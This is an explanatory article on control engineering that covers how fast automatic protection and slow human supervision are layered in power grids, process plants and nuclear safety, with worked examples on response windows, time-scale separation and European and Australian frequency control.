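# Separate time scales for automatic protection and human supervision in control design

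## Why fast responses are automated and slow ones left to people

In engineering, control means measuring a process and acting on it to keep it within bounds, for example by holding a tank at the right level or an aircraft at a safe speed. In large systems, engineers usually automate the responses that must come within milliseconds or seconds and leave people the decisions that can wait for minutes or hours. Power grids, process plants such as refineries and chemical works, airliners, and financial markets all work this way. Exchanges, for example, stop trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. The equipment in these four fields has little in common, but designers in each have had to work out how much time there is to respond to a disturbance, and who or what can act in that time.

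Control designers use a hierarchy of layers, each with its own speed, measurements and authority. The operator works in the slow upper layers and may be a control room engineer in a grid or plant, a pilot in an aircraft, or an official in a market.

### Regulation, protection and supervision

An ordinary house has such a hierarchy. The thermostat regulates continuously, measuring the room temperature and adjusting the boiler to keep it near a target. The fuse protects a circuit by melting when the current passes a limit. The householder supervises by choosing the target temperature, working out why the fuse blew and deciding whether it is safe to fit a new one.

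| | What it measures | What it may do | Usual speed in a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | One quantity, continuously, against a target | Make small, reversible adjustments | Seconds to minutes |
| Protection | One or a few quantities, against a limit | Trip, block or disconnect | Milliseconds |
| Supervision | The state of the whole system, with forecasts and reports | Change targets, start and stop equipment, override, restore | Minutes to days |

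The grid time scales come from *On an Information and Control Architecture for Future Electric Energy Systems* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Protection acts in milliseconds, and the governors of individual generators, which control the flow of steam or water to a turbine, act in seconds. A central signal that adjusts many generators together works over seconds to minutes, and the scheduling of power stations works over hours to days.

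Protection is defined by more than speed. A level switch in a chemical plant may take half a minute to act and still be protection, because it takes one drastic action at one setting, and a person then has to bring the process back to normal.

Frequency, the number of cycles per second of the alternating current, best illustrates regulation in a grid. It is 50 in Europe and 60 in North America, and conventional generators spin in step with it. When customers draw more power than the power stations supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the machines speed up and the frequency rises. A steady frequency means that supply and demand match. Because frequency is nearly the same everywhere in a connected grid, a governor in any power station can respond to the balance of the whole grid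 by measuring frequency at its own generator, without waiting for a message. The measurement doesn't show where a shortfall arose or which lines are close to overload.

### The response window

Whether a person can do a job in time comes down to an inequality. Nuclear safety analysts give it a precise form. In guidelines from 2012 on fires in nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts the clock at the initiating event and stops it when action no longer helps, typically because equipment or the reactor core has suffered irreversible damage. Everything that has to happen in between must fit:

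delay + detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time until harm

A fault may exist for some time before any instrument shows it, and the NRC's scheme counts an operator action only if a cue prompts it. This delay comes from the system. The response window is the time left after this delay, from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. Action includes walking to the equipment, fetching tools and putting on protective clothing. Process engineers count from the dangerous failure itself and call the whole interval the process safety time.

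If the outlet of a 10,000-litre tank jams shut when the tank holds its normal 6,000 litres, a pump delivering 200 litres a minute will fill the remaining space in 20 minutes. A high-level alarm set at 8,000 litres sounds 10 minutes after the jam, which leaves a response window of 10 minutes. The operator might need one minute to notice the alarm, three to work out that the outlet has jammed, one to decide to stop the inflow and three to walk to the inlet valve and close it. The inflow then stops 18 minutes after the jam, before the tank overflows.

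With a pump that delivers 800 litres a minute, the tank overflows after five minutes, but the operator's part of the response alone takes eight. Even an alarm at the first rise in level would come too late. A switch that automatically closes the inlet valve at 9,500 litres acts 37 seconds before the tank would overflow, which is ample time if the valve closes in 20.

At the old flow rate, the switch trips after 17.5 minutes, half a minute before the operator would have closed the valve by hand. An operator who wants to avoid an unnecessary shutdown must now act before the switch trips, with 2.5 minutes less to do so. Lowering the alarm to 7,000 litres restores the margin but causes more false alarms. Designers of layered systems often face this trade-off, because the slower layers need room to work below the protection setting.

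The inequality is less certain than it looks, because the times on its left side vary from crew to crew. If the first operator had taken six minutes over the diagnosis instead of three, the total would have been 21 minutes and the tank would have overflowed. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) warns that a single figure for the time required can hide this variation among crews and plant conditions. The NRC's later method for estimating human error, IDHEAS-ECA, accounts for it by giving running out of time its own probability. If Pc is the chance that the crew makes a mistake given adequate time, and Pt is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). With an illustrative 1% for mistakes and 5% for lack of time, the chance of failure is just under 6%. Most of that comes from lack of time, so better training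 in diagnosis would help such a crew mainly by making it faster.

Decision time is the hardest term to estimate, since people can put a decision off. A 2023 supplement to the *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body) covers when a crew will abandon a nuclear control room because of fire. If smoke and heat fill the room, the crew must leave, and analysts can calculate roughly when. If the fire instead burns cables elsewhere and the crew loses control of the plant piece by piece, nothing forces them to leave, and they may wait until too little time remains to shut the reactor down from outside the control room. The supplement therefore has analysts first reserve the time needed for that shutdown and count only the remainder as time for deciding.

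### Slow people and colliding layers

People are too slow to respond to some events, as the larger pump showed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge sorted failures by how much time they allow for a response. Manual shutdown works if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. For cases in between, she suggested drilling operators until their response is automatic, or having machines take the first steps and a practised operator the rest.

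Operators need time to understand a process as well as time to react to it. Bainbridge pointed this out, noting that operators of manually run plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has had no such preparation. Watching more closely is not a solution, because vigilance experiments show that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

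Time pressure also makes people less reliable. In *Item B-17*, a 1982 assessment of which safety actions nuclear plants should automate, NRC staff assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period of an emergency and once in 1,000 later on. The staff used these figures to rank the problem and called the uncertainties very large. On these figures, operators fail a tenth as often once the rush is over, which supports giving them the later work. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, on the ground that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with it. Regulators therefore don't always require automation when the response window is short, since preparation can sometimes make people quick enough. GlobalSpec, a supplier of technical standards, lists a 2019 standard,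 *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, with criteria for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or a machine must.

Dividing control by speed would be useful even if people could react in a millisecond, because layers that act at similar speeds disturb each other. For example, an automatic valve may hold the level in a tank while a second controller adjusts the target level to suit the rest of the plant. If the second controller acts while the valve is still moving, it responds to a level that has not yet settled, the valve then responds to the new target, and the two can keep oscillating. To prevent this, the upper controller has to wait for the valve to finish. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) calls for the slower layer to be at least five times slower than the layer beneath it. Xie and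 colleagues explain that such a gap lets designers treat the faster loops as already settled at each time scale, which turns one unmanageable problem into several ordinary ones. This simplification is valid only under certain mathematical conditions.

Separation also lets each layer use the information that suits its speed. Goel, Chen and Wierman (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow*, observe that in both power grids and the human body, scattered components react quickly to local information while central ones react slowly with a wider view. They designed a controller on this pattern and proved that its cost stays within a constant factor of the best possible with full knowledge of the future. This guarantee limits how badly the controller can do under any sequence of disturbances, but still allows considerable waste. A cyclist on a rough path similarly steers by eye along a line chosen some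 way ahead while reflexes absorb the bumps. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) models this combination of slow, accurate vision and fast, inaccurate reflex, and reports that the model predicted how people behaved in a biking simulator.

### Why people stay in the slow layer

None of this explains why the slow layer should include people. Computers can also be programmed to act slowly, and they already calculate much of the scheduling in power grids.

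The most familiar reason to leave slow responses to people is that unforeseen situations occur. A designer can automate a response only to a situation that somebody has thought of, and Bainbridge noted that operators are left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so plants rely on the operator to fill in what is missing. Engineers tend to regard the variability of human performance as a liability and try to remove it, but *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reply to Bainbridge's paper, argues that few of the usual safety measures would work without it. Both views have some merit, because variability makes it harder to calculate whether a crew will respond in time but also lets the crew improvise when no procedure fits. Which effect dominates depends heavily on how much time the crew has.

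People also settle conflicts between goals. A level switch protects a tank without accounting for what the plant loses when the flow stops. Bainbridge advised automating shutdown where it is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so someone must keep it flying while weighing a damaged engine against the distance to the nearest runway. Grid operators make similar choices when they can relieve an overloaded line only by cutting off some customers or running expensive power stations. A designer could program the weight of each goal in advance, but would have to know which goals would conflict.

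People restore service for a more practical reason. Automatic protection works well for disconnecting equipment because that is usually the safe thing to do, but reconnecting it is riskier. Before closing a breaker, somebody needs to know whether the fault has gone, whether a repair crew is working on the line and whether the rest of the grid can take the load. Much of this information reaches the control room by telephone. Xie and colleagues say restoration takes hours or days, and longer after severe damage, so there is time to check.

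Finally, somebody has to answer for the decision. Bainbridge expected people to keep a substantial role in automated systems partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems without one. That observation describes public attitudes in 1983 and does not prove that human involvement makes a system safer, but it fits the way institutions work. A regulator or a court can ask an operator why she cut off a town, but if a relay did it, they have to ask whoever chose its settings, perhaps years earlier.

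Keeping people for these purposes has a drawback that designers often overlook. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) stress that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner when the automatic system fails and the process is behaving abnormally. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training.

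Automatic regulation can also use up the time the operator has to respond. Suppose the tank has a slow leak and an automatic inlet valve. As the leak grows, the valve opens a little further each hour and the level stays at exactly 6,000 litres. The operator's display shows nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level starts to drop, by which time the leak is large. Bainbridge called this camouflage and proposed that the automatic system also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements. On the tank, that means an alarm on the valve's position as well as on the level.

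## How controllers running at different speeds avoid disturbing each other

When one controller holds the level in a tank and another adjusts the target, they form nested loops, with a fast inner loop and a slow outer one. The designer of the outer loop would like to leave the inner loop out of the calculations by assuming that the level reaches each new target at once.

### Treating the fast layer as settled

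The mathematics behind this assumption is called singular perturbation, and Xie and colleagues count it among the foundations of the layered grid. It applies to systems that split into a slow state x, such as the target, and a fast state z, such as the level:

dx/dt = f(x, z)

ε dz/dt = g(x, z)

The functions f and g describe how x and z respond to both states, and ε is a small positive number, roughly the ratio of the fast layer's settling time to the slow layer's. Dividing the second equation by ε shows that z changes quickly unless g is close to zero. So z moves quickly to the value where g(x, z) = 0 and stays near it while x drifts. Setting ε to zero reduces the second equation to g(x, z) = 0, which gives z as a function of x. Substituting this function into the first equation leaves a reduced model with only the slow state.

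The reduced model is reliable only under certain conditions. With x held constant, the fast layer must settle by itself, and reasonably quickly, everywhere in the operating range. If it oscillates when left alone, slowing the upper layer will not help. The reduced model must also be stable, and ε must be below some threshold. Such a threshold provably exists, but finding its value requires detailed knowledge of the system. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee usually covers only disturbances that leave the system fairly close to its normal state.

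### What happens as the layers come closer

Take a power station whose primary loop brings its output y to a set-point u with a time constant T of 5 seconds, which means that it closes about 63% of any gap in that time. A secondary controller compares the output with the required value r and moves the set-point at a rate proportional to the difference, with gain k:

T dy/dt = u − y

du/dt = k (r − y)

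The second equation is integral control, because the set-point accumulates the error and stops moving only when the error is zero. A designer who assumes the primary loop has settled sets y = u and expects the error to shrink smoothly with a time constant of 1/k. Measuring time in units of 1/k puts the equations in singular perturbation form, with ε = kT.

The roots of T s² + s + k = 0 determine how the two equations behave together. Their damping ratio is 1/(2√(kT)). The output approaches its target without swinging if this ratio is above 1. Below 1, it overshoots and swings, with more swings before it settles as the ratio gets smaller.

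| Gain k (per second) | Secondary time constant 1/k | Damping ratio | Overshoot | With a second 5 s lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 s | 2.2 | None | Settles without swinging |
| 0.2 | 5 s | 0.5 | 16% | Swings, damping ratio 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 s | 0.22 | 49% | Swings grow without limit |

At k = 0.01, the error shrinks with a time constant of about 95 seconds, so ignoring the primary loop misestimates the time constant by only 5%. The error begins to oscillate above k = 0.05, where the secondary time constant is four times the primary one. The rule of thumb that each layer should be at least five times slower than the one beneath it therefore avoids oscillation by a small margin. At any gain above 0.05, the oscillations fade with the same 10-second time constant, so raising the gain further only makes them larger and more frequent.

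The last column shows what happens if the equipment has a second 5-second lag, perhaps in a valve, that the designer left out of the model. The equation becomes T² s³ + 2T s² + s + k = 0, and the loop is stable only if k is less than 2/T, or 0.4. At exactly 0.4 the output oscillates indefinitely, with a period of about 31 seconds. The designer's model does not show this limit, because with one lag the loop is stable at every gain. A controller with k = 0.01 is at one-fortieth of the limit and works well whether or not the second lag exists. A slow controller can therefore be designed with very little knowledge of the layer beneath it.

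### The case against faster secondary control

Grid engineers have relied on that tolerance since the late 1940s. When a power station fails, the governors of the remaining generators stop the fall in frequency within seconds. This primary control leaves the frequency slightly low, because a governor adds power in proportion to the deviation and would withdraw it if the deviation vanished. Secondary control, or automatic generation control (AGC), accumulates the remaining error and adjusts set-points over minutes until the error is gone. Tertiary control then reschedules the power stations to reduce costs.

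Simpson-Porco and Monshizadeh (2021), in *Diagonal Stability of Systems with Rank-1 Interconnections*, explain why AGC is slow. Its purpose is to rebalance supply and demand smoothly between one economic rescheduling and the next, so it doesn't need to be fast. Speeding it up would also be risky, because nobody has accurate models of how turbines, governors and customers' loads behave over seconds, and measuring, filtering and sending signals adds delay. They quote an earlier account, which held that "reduction in the response time of AGC is neither possible nor desired". In terms of the example above, engineers kept k small because they knew neither T nor the number of lags.

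They write that this practice had no general proof of stability before their paper. They model the whole grid with primary control as the fast layer and AGC as the slow one, and prove that the combination is stable if every AGC integral time constant exceeds some minimum. The literature gives values of 30 to 200 seconds for these constants in practice. Operators don't have the data to calculate the minimum, so the proof does not establish that 30 seconds is enough. A faster AGC might also be stable, since the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The proof does support the engineers' experience that a slow enough AGC works without a detailed model.

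The same paper covers controllers that run side by side at the same speed. Large grids are divided into areas with separate operators, each running its own AGC. The AGC multiplies the area's frequency error by a weight, adds the deviation in the power the area exports, and drives the sum to zero. The stability proof holds for any positive weights, so the areas can choose them without consulting each other. The areas would not disturb each other if each weight matched the area's own natural response, in megawatts per hertz, because the sum would then react only to imbalances inside the area. Nobody can measure that response reliably, and North American guidelines advise operators to err toward higher weights. The analysis supports this advice because weights that are too low reduce the guaranteed stability margin, although weights that are too high make an area more sensitive to its own disturbances.

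### Inverters and the compression of layers

The claim that a faster AGC is impossible rested partly on the equipment, because a steam turbine cannot change its output quickly. Inverters, the electronic converters that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid, can change theirs quickly. John Simpson-Porco, who co-wrote the 2021 proof, reopens the question with Dall'Anese and other colleagues in a 2026 tutorial, *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems*. They accept that slow AGC suited a grid of turbines, but point out that it leaves the speed of inverters largely unused.

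Inverters also weaken the assumptions that made the layers easy to separate. In a grid of spinning generators, electrical transients in the lines die out long before the generators respond, so designers can ignore them. The internal control loops of inverters can overlap in time scale with both the transients and the generators. The simplified primary layer is stable whenever its gains are positive, but finding general stability conditions for detailed models of grids that mix generators and inverters remains a research problem. The usual simplified model of an inverter also assumes that it has power to spare and never reaches its current limit. Large solar or battery plants add delays because a central controller has to measure the output and send commands to many inverters. In one set of plants that the tutorial cites, controllers sampled every 60 to 1,000 milliseconds and commands took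 9 to 750 milliseconds to arrive. Such delays can destabilise a plant that is stable in a model without them.

The simplified models can still be accurate. Dall'Anese and colleagues compared theirs with a much more detailed simulation of a standard 39-node test grid after a sudden load increase of 250 MW. The typical error in frequency was between 1.8% and 8.0% of the largest deviation over ten seconds, and at most 2.4% after the first two seconds. Most of the error thus came while the fast dynamics were under way, so it matters a good deal to a controller that acts over seconds but little to one that acts over minutes.

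The tutorial turns to feedback optimization to close the gap between secondary and tertiary control. At present, a tertiary program forecasts demand, calculates the cheapest schedule from a model of the grid and issues set-points that grow outdated before the next run, often 5 to 15 minutes later. Feedback optimization instead runs the steps of an optimization algorithm continuously as a controller, using measurements in place of the model's predictions. In its simplest form, each area has a price that rises while the area is short of power and falls while it has too much. Each power station raises its output as long as the price exceeds the cost of its next megawatt-hour. Overloaded lines add surcharges. The outputs stop changing when the area is in balance and all stations that can still adjust their output have the same marginal cost, which is the cheapest arrangement if no line is full.

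The controller needs only the sensitivities, meaning how far a change in each set-point eventually shifts the frequency and line flows, and no forecast. The sensitivities apply only after the grid settles, so the controller still has to run slowly enough for primary control to finish responding between updates.

The most conservative of the tutorial's designs keeps the existing schedule and uses feedback optimization only to distribute AGC's corrections without overloading lines. The conditions for its stability are still an open problem. Another design, which the tutorial develops but does not simulate, coordinates the grid operator with virtual power plants, which are groups of small devices that act together as one station.

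Dall'Anese and colleagues tested the design that merges secondary control with economic scheduling by simulating an hour on the 39-node grid, with three data centres as fluctuating loads. They tuned the new controller and a conventional hierarchy to the same 21-second time constant so that neither had an advantage in speed. Typical frequency deviation was 93 millihertz with the new controller and 144 with the hierarchy. The new controller exceeded the cost of a perfectly informed schedule by $90, compared with $289 for the hierarchy, because it adjusted the schedule continuously instead of waiting up to 15 minutes for the next one.

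The saving came with a loss of safety margin. A controller that finds the cheapest operating point often runs a line exactly at its limit, so small tracking errors become overloads. The conventional hierarchy was less efficient and had some slack by accident. Lowering the limits in the merged controller by 3% cut its overloads to 8.2 MWh, below the conventional 9.4 MWh, and raised its excess cost to $111. With a 10% margin, the figures were 4.2 MWh and $171. The merged controller was still better on both measures, but only with a deliberate margin to replace the slack. These results come from one simulated hour on a test grid, so they cannot show how large the margin should be on a real grid.

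Removing the gap between primary and secondary control takes a different method, because an integral controller acts only as error accumulates. The tutorial's fast controller runs a model of the grid alongside the real one, estimates from the difference in frequency how much load has been added, and immediately commands inverters to supply that amount. Ordinary AGC then moves the burden to the large generators over the following minutes. If the model is exact, the estimation errors decay at a rate the designer chooses, regardless of how the inverters respond, so the mathematics requires no separation of time scales. In simulation, the controller quickly restored the frequency after the 250 MW load increase. However, the test measured frequency at the node where the load was added, which is probably a favourable place to measure it.

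The weak point is the exact model, because the fast controller has to know the inertia, lags and gains that AGC can ignore. A mistake like the missing second lag in the example could make it unstable. Dall'Anese and colleagues recommend designing with a simple model, testing the result on a detailed one, and restoring whatever the simple model wrongly left out. On a real grid this work would not end, because new plants and software updates keep changing the fast layer. Dall'Anese and colleagues list what engineers must recheck after such changes as an open question. Xie and colleagues credit the separation of scales for the grid's reliability, but Dall'Anese and colleagues describe it as a patch that accumulated as engineers added layers, and ask whether grids still need it.

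### Trips and people

The tutorial does not cover protection, and the methods above would be hard to apply to it. They analyze how a continuous state returns to equilibrium under fixed equations. When a relay disconnects a power station, the equations change instantly, and the remaining grid may settle at a different equilibrium or not settle at all. The proof for AGC also assumes that each area has enough reserve to cover the disturbance, but losing a large station can exhaust that reserve.

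A mathematically stable system can still trip a relay. Suppose the power station in the example has to raise its output by 100 MW, and a relay disconnects its line if the increase exceeds 130 MW. With a single lag, the equations are stable at both k = 0.2 and k = 1. The increase peaks at 116 MW when k = 0.2, so the line stays in service, but it peaks at 149 MW when k = 1, which trips the relay. Dall'Anese and colleagues discuss filters that would adjust a controller's commands as the system nears a limit. These filters might avoid some such trips, but Dall'Anese and colleagues regard their use across a mixed grid as unfinished research.

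Operators are even harder to describe in these terms because they have no fixed gain or time constant. An operator may do nothing for ten minutes, make one large change, and then try something else after a telephone call. Operators can also overshoot, for example by ordering more generation before the last order has taken effect, just as someone who keeps turning up a shower before the hot water arrives gets scalded. Unlike the controller with k = 1, an operator can decide to wait. She can also switch an automatic loop to manual, which removes the fast layer that the reduced model depends on and leaves her to do that layer's work at human speed.

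## Primary, secondary and tertiary frequency control in power grids

Grid operators keep a separate reserve of spare capacity for each of the three layers of frequency control. After a power station fails, the reserves take over from one another during the next hour. Suppose a 900 MW generator trips in a 50 Hz grid the size of continental Europe's. The grid has two areas, A and B, each with its own operator, and the generator is in B.

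### The first thirty seconds

At first, the missing 900 MW comes from the energy stored in the spinning machines, and the frequency falls, more quickly if the grid has less inertia. This inertial response follows from physics, without a person or device triggering it.

Governors respond within a few seconds, each according to a setting called droop:

s = −(Δf / fₙ) / (ΔP / Pₙ)

Here Δf is the deviation from the normal frequency fₙ, and ΔP is the resulting change in the output of a generator whose rated output is Pₙ. Droop is therefore the percentage fall in frequency that would move a generator through its whole output range. If the frequency falls by 50 millihertz (mHz), or 0.1%, a 500 MW generator with a droop of 5% raises its output by 2% of its rated output, or 10 MW. With a droop of 4%, it would add 12.5 MW.

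A grid's frequency characteristic, in megawatts per hertz, measures how much the whole grid's power balance responds to a change in frequency. UCTE's *Load-Frequency Control and Performance* (2004), a handbook from the association that then coordinated continental Europe's grid operators, gives 18,000 MW/Hz when customers are using 300 GW. Customers provide about a sixth of that, because motors slow down with the frequency and draw less power. A 900 MW shortfall therefore lowers the frequency by 900/18,000 = 0.05 Hz, to 49.95 Hz. Governors supply 750 MW of the shortfall, and customers use 150 MW less.

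UCTE sized the primary reserve for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, roughly two large generating units failing together. At night, with 150 GW of demand, the grid's power-frequency characteristic is 16,500 MW/Hz and the frequency settles about 180 mHz low. The frequency dips further before the governors fully respond, and the design allows a dip of up to 800 mHz below the nominal 50 Hz. Automatic disconnection of customers starts at 49 Hz, which leaves a margin of 200 mHz. UCTE allotted 50 mHz of this margin in case the frequency was already low, 20 mHz for insensitive governors, 50 mHz for a deeper dip near the failed station and 80 mHz for errors in the model.

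Under the rules, the primary reserve had to respond fully within 15 seconds to losses below 1,500 MW, and had up to 30 seconds for larger ones. An operator would see the frequency drop and level off before having time to act.

### The area control error

Primary control has stopped the fall, but the frequency is still low, and A's generators are sending B power that nobody scheduled. Secondary control has to correct both. A computer in each area's control centre calculates the sum that AGC drives to zero, called the area control error, G:

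G = (P_meas − P_prog) + K (f_meas − f₀)

The first bracket is the area's measured exports minus its scheduled exports, with imports counted as negative. The second is the frequency deviation, and K is a fixed estimate of the area's frequency characteristic. A negative G means the area must generate more. Suppose A's characteristic is 12,000 MW/Hz and B's is 6,000 MW/Hz.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
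| Primary response to −0.05 Hz | +600 MW | +300 MW |
| Exports minus schedule | +600 MW | −600 MW |
| K × frequency deviation | −600 MW | −300 MW |
| Area control error | 0 | −900 MW |

A's controller does nothing and B's orders 900 MW, although neither calculation uses any information about which generator tripped. Without the K term, A's controller would respond to the 600 MW of unscheduled exports by cutting generation while the frequency was still low. One purpose of the term is to discourage this withdrawal, according to a definition by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. The US energy regulator FERC quotes the definition in *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard* (2014). If A set K 10% too low, its controller would cut generation by 60 MW, and if A set it 10% too high, the controller would add 60 MW. This is why UCTE, like the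 North American guidelines, let operators set K slightly high.

The controller accumulates the error over time, as the previous section described. Current continental rules, in *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019) from ENTSO-E, UCTE's successor, give typical integral time constants of 50 to 200 seconds and a recalculation every one to five seconds. With no proportional term, and if the power stations kept up, B's controller would order 95% of the missing power within five minutes at a time constant of 100 seconds, and 78% at 200 seconds.

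Some power stations can change their output much faster than others. UCTE gives 2% to 4% of rated output per minute for hard coal, so a 500 MW unit might add 75 MW in five minutes. A hydroelectric station with a reservoir can change its output by 1.5% to 2.5% per second and cover its whole range in about a minute.

An area normally has one secondary controller because several integral controllers working in parallel on slightly different measurements can push against each other. In *A multiplex, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control*, Strenge, Schultz and colleagues (2020) modelled small grids with no central controller and kept them stable by letting each controller's accumulated error decay, which left a small permanent deviation in frequency.

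Secondary control starts automatically under human supervision. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) describes operators monitoring the area control error and keeping it within limits. European operators can also freeze the controller's output or enter a value manually. ENTSO-E recommends that they consider resetting the accumulated error before returning to automatic control, because that error may no longer match the actual imbalance and could produce wrong orders.

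### Manual reserves and telephone calls

Once the frequency is back at 50 Hz, most of B's automatic reserve is in use and would not be available for a second failure. Tertiary control frees it again. The operator triggers this layer by hand in response to imbalances she observes or expects. She can see how much automatic reserve remains and the forecasts for the next hour, and she might order gas turbines or hydroelectric stations to start. As their power arrives, the area control error turns positive and the automatic controller calls for less reserve power.

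If a deviation persists, people in different countries have to coordinate. Two coordination centres monitor the continental frequency. When it has been more than 100 mHz off for five minutes, or more than 50 mHz off for 15 minutes, they look for operators whose area control error exceeds 375 MW in the direction that worsens the deviation. They telephone those control rooms to ask about the cause, the measures taken and when these will take effect. After 10 minutes in the first case or 20 in the second, they hold a conference call in which operators agree who will send power to whom.

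European reserves have standard full activation times, within which the full amount ordered must be delivered. *Rethinking Frequency Control in Power Systems* (Kërçi, Vaca and colleagues, 2026) gives 30 seconds for the primary reserve, 5 minutes for the automatic secondary reserve and 12.5 minutes for the manual reserve. North America uses the same layers but has fewer common figures for them. A NERC definition reproduced in PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025) places secondary control in the "minutes" time frame and includes the dispatcher's manual orders, whereas ENTSO-E treats manual reserves as what was formerly called tertiary control. According to a NERC petition to the regulator, NERC's standard for recovery after a large loss sets a period for returning the area control error to defined values. Kërçi and colleagues list 5 minutes for automatic generation control in Texas.

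| Layer | European reserve and full activation time | North American counterpart | Trigger | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Frequency containment reserve, 30 s | Governor response, seconds | Device at each unit | Frequency drops, then levels off |
| Secondary | Automatic frequency restoration reserve, 5 min | AGC and manual dispatch, minutes (AGC 5 min in Texas) | Computer in the control centre, sometimes the operator | Area control error |
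| Tertiary | Manual frequency restoration reserve, 12.5 min, then replacement reserve | Operator dispatch, tens of minutes | Operator | Remaining reserves, forecasts |

### How the layers arose

Governors regulated the speed of single machines, and the upper layers of control became necessary when utilities connected their grids. NERC explains that utilities connected to share standby plant, since an isolated utility needs as much as its biggest running unit produces. The connecting lines then carried unscheduled power, and someone had to decide whose generators should correct it. Kërçi and colleagues date the layered structure to the late 1920s. They quote a 1932 paper that treated the flow between two systems as more a problem of load than of frequency and recommended automatic equipment for it. UCTE's list of earlier rules includes one from 1955 on applying load-frequency control in western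 Europe.

### The proposal to remove two layers

Kërçi and colleagues argue that grids dominated by inverters no longer need this structure. Two of them work for EirGrid, the Irish grid operator, and one for its Australian counterpart, AEMO. They would keep only primary control, for imbalances lasting from about 100 milliseconds to 5 minutes, and a real-time energy market that reschedules power stations every few minutes. Their objections to the existing layers include slowness, communication delays, dependence on one central controller, exposure to cyber-attack and the use of manual control.

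Kërçi and colleagues' central argument is that if primary control responds strongly enough, droop leaves too little error for secondary control (AGC) to correct. Their example is the 20 GW of batteries that AEMO expects in Australia by the early 2030s. With a droop of 1.7%, these batteries would supply 235 MW for every 10 mHz of deviation beyond a dead band of 15 mHz, the range in which they do not respond. The largest sudden losses in Australia rarely exceed 700 to 800 MW, and they put the resulting deviation at about 30 mHz. Adding the dead band makes it 45 to 50 mHz, well inside Australia's normal range of 150 mHz either side of 50 Hz.

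The real-time market would take over the slower work. Australia has rescheduled its power stations every five minutes since 1998. When it lost about 2.7 GW of generation at 13:08 on 13 February 2024, the 13:10 market run began to replace that power within five minutes of the loss. A five-minute market is about as fast as automatic generation control (AGC), and it can use nearly every sizeable power station, while AGC uses only some.

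The proposal would also require all plants, including wind and solar farms, to respond to small frequency deviations at all times, as Australia has required since 2020. This adds wear to generators. Wind farms running at full output can't raise their output, only lower it, so they lose revenue when the frequency is high and cannot help when it is low.

### Evidence for and against

The Australian rule seems to have worked. Kërçi and colleagues compare the loss of 530 MW at the Loy Yang B power station in January 2018 with the loss of 579 MW there in January 2025. After the second, the frequency fell less and recovered much faster. AEMO reports that recovery from large failures now takes 10 to 20 seconds, so little is left for AGC to correct. In Tasmania, the frequency was much steadier during an hour in February 2026 when the cable to the mainland provided primary control than during an earlier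 hour that day when it did not. AGC was running in all these cases, so they show that AGC cannot make up for weak primary control, but not what would happen without AGC.

Ireland does not use automatic generation control (AGC). During six windy hours in January 2024, its wind farms responded only to frequency deviations above 200 mHz for three hours and to any above 15 mHz for the other three. The frequency was steadier with the narrower setting, and control room operators had to issue fewer manual instructions. The largest deviations have also shrunk in recent years, mainly because of batteries, although inverters now supply more of the power.

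Ireland has removed the automatic controller from the secondary layer, and its operators still correct the frequency by manually instructing power stations to raise or lower their output. Strong primary control probably makes this feasible, since it holds the frequency while they decide. The operators also work within a wider standard range, 200 mHz either side of 50 Hz, compared with 50 mHz in continental Europe. Great Britain has the same range as Ireland and also runs no AGC. It met its frequency target in 2024, according to its grid operator, NESO.

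The only direct comparison comes from a simulation by Kërçi and colleagues, who ran a detailed model of the Irish grid, with 302 wind farms and 20 conventional generators, through a day of random load changes, ramps and jumps.

| Scenario | Standard deviation of frequency | Time outside ±200 mHz |
|---|---|---|
| AGC, no primary control from wind | 177 mHz | 12.25% |
| AGC and primary control from wind | 116 mHz | 8.64% |
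| Primary control from wind, no AGC | 118 mHz | 9.12% |
| Inverters only, no AGC | 86 mHz | 3.82% |

Adding primary control from wind farms greatly reduced the time spent outside the range, and removing AGC afterwards added only about seven minutes a day. The simulated disturbances were severe, and even the best scenario would spend about 20,000 minutes a year outside the range, against a European target of 15,000, so the differences between rows are more informative than the absolute figures. The four scenarios vary the controls and the generators but do not test the real-time market, which is half of the proposal.

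Kërçi and colleagues acknowledge that the old structure is relatively simple, has a century of operating experience behind it and has coped with extreme events. They also credit it with preventing oscillations between layers by running them at separate speeds, and with handling frequency and the flows between areas together, largely independently of energy markets. They call for trials on real grids and accept that their time scales may not suit every system. Their approach still separates control layers by speed, but within the inverter and at much higher speeds. An inverter has an inner control loop, an outer loop and a frequency controller, each about ten times slower than the one inside it.

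The flows between areas are the harder problem for a grid with many operators. Operators use the area control error to assign each imbalance to the area that caused it. Kërçi and colleagues would leave these flows to the market. Australia does so successfully, but a single market dispatches its whole grid. Continental Europe has more than 20 control blocks, and market participants there mostly schedule their own plants.

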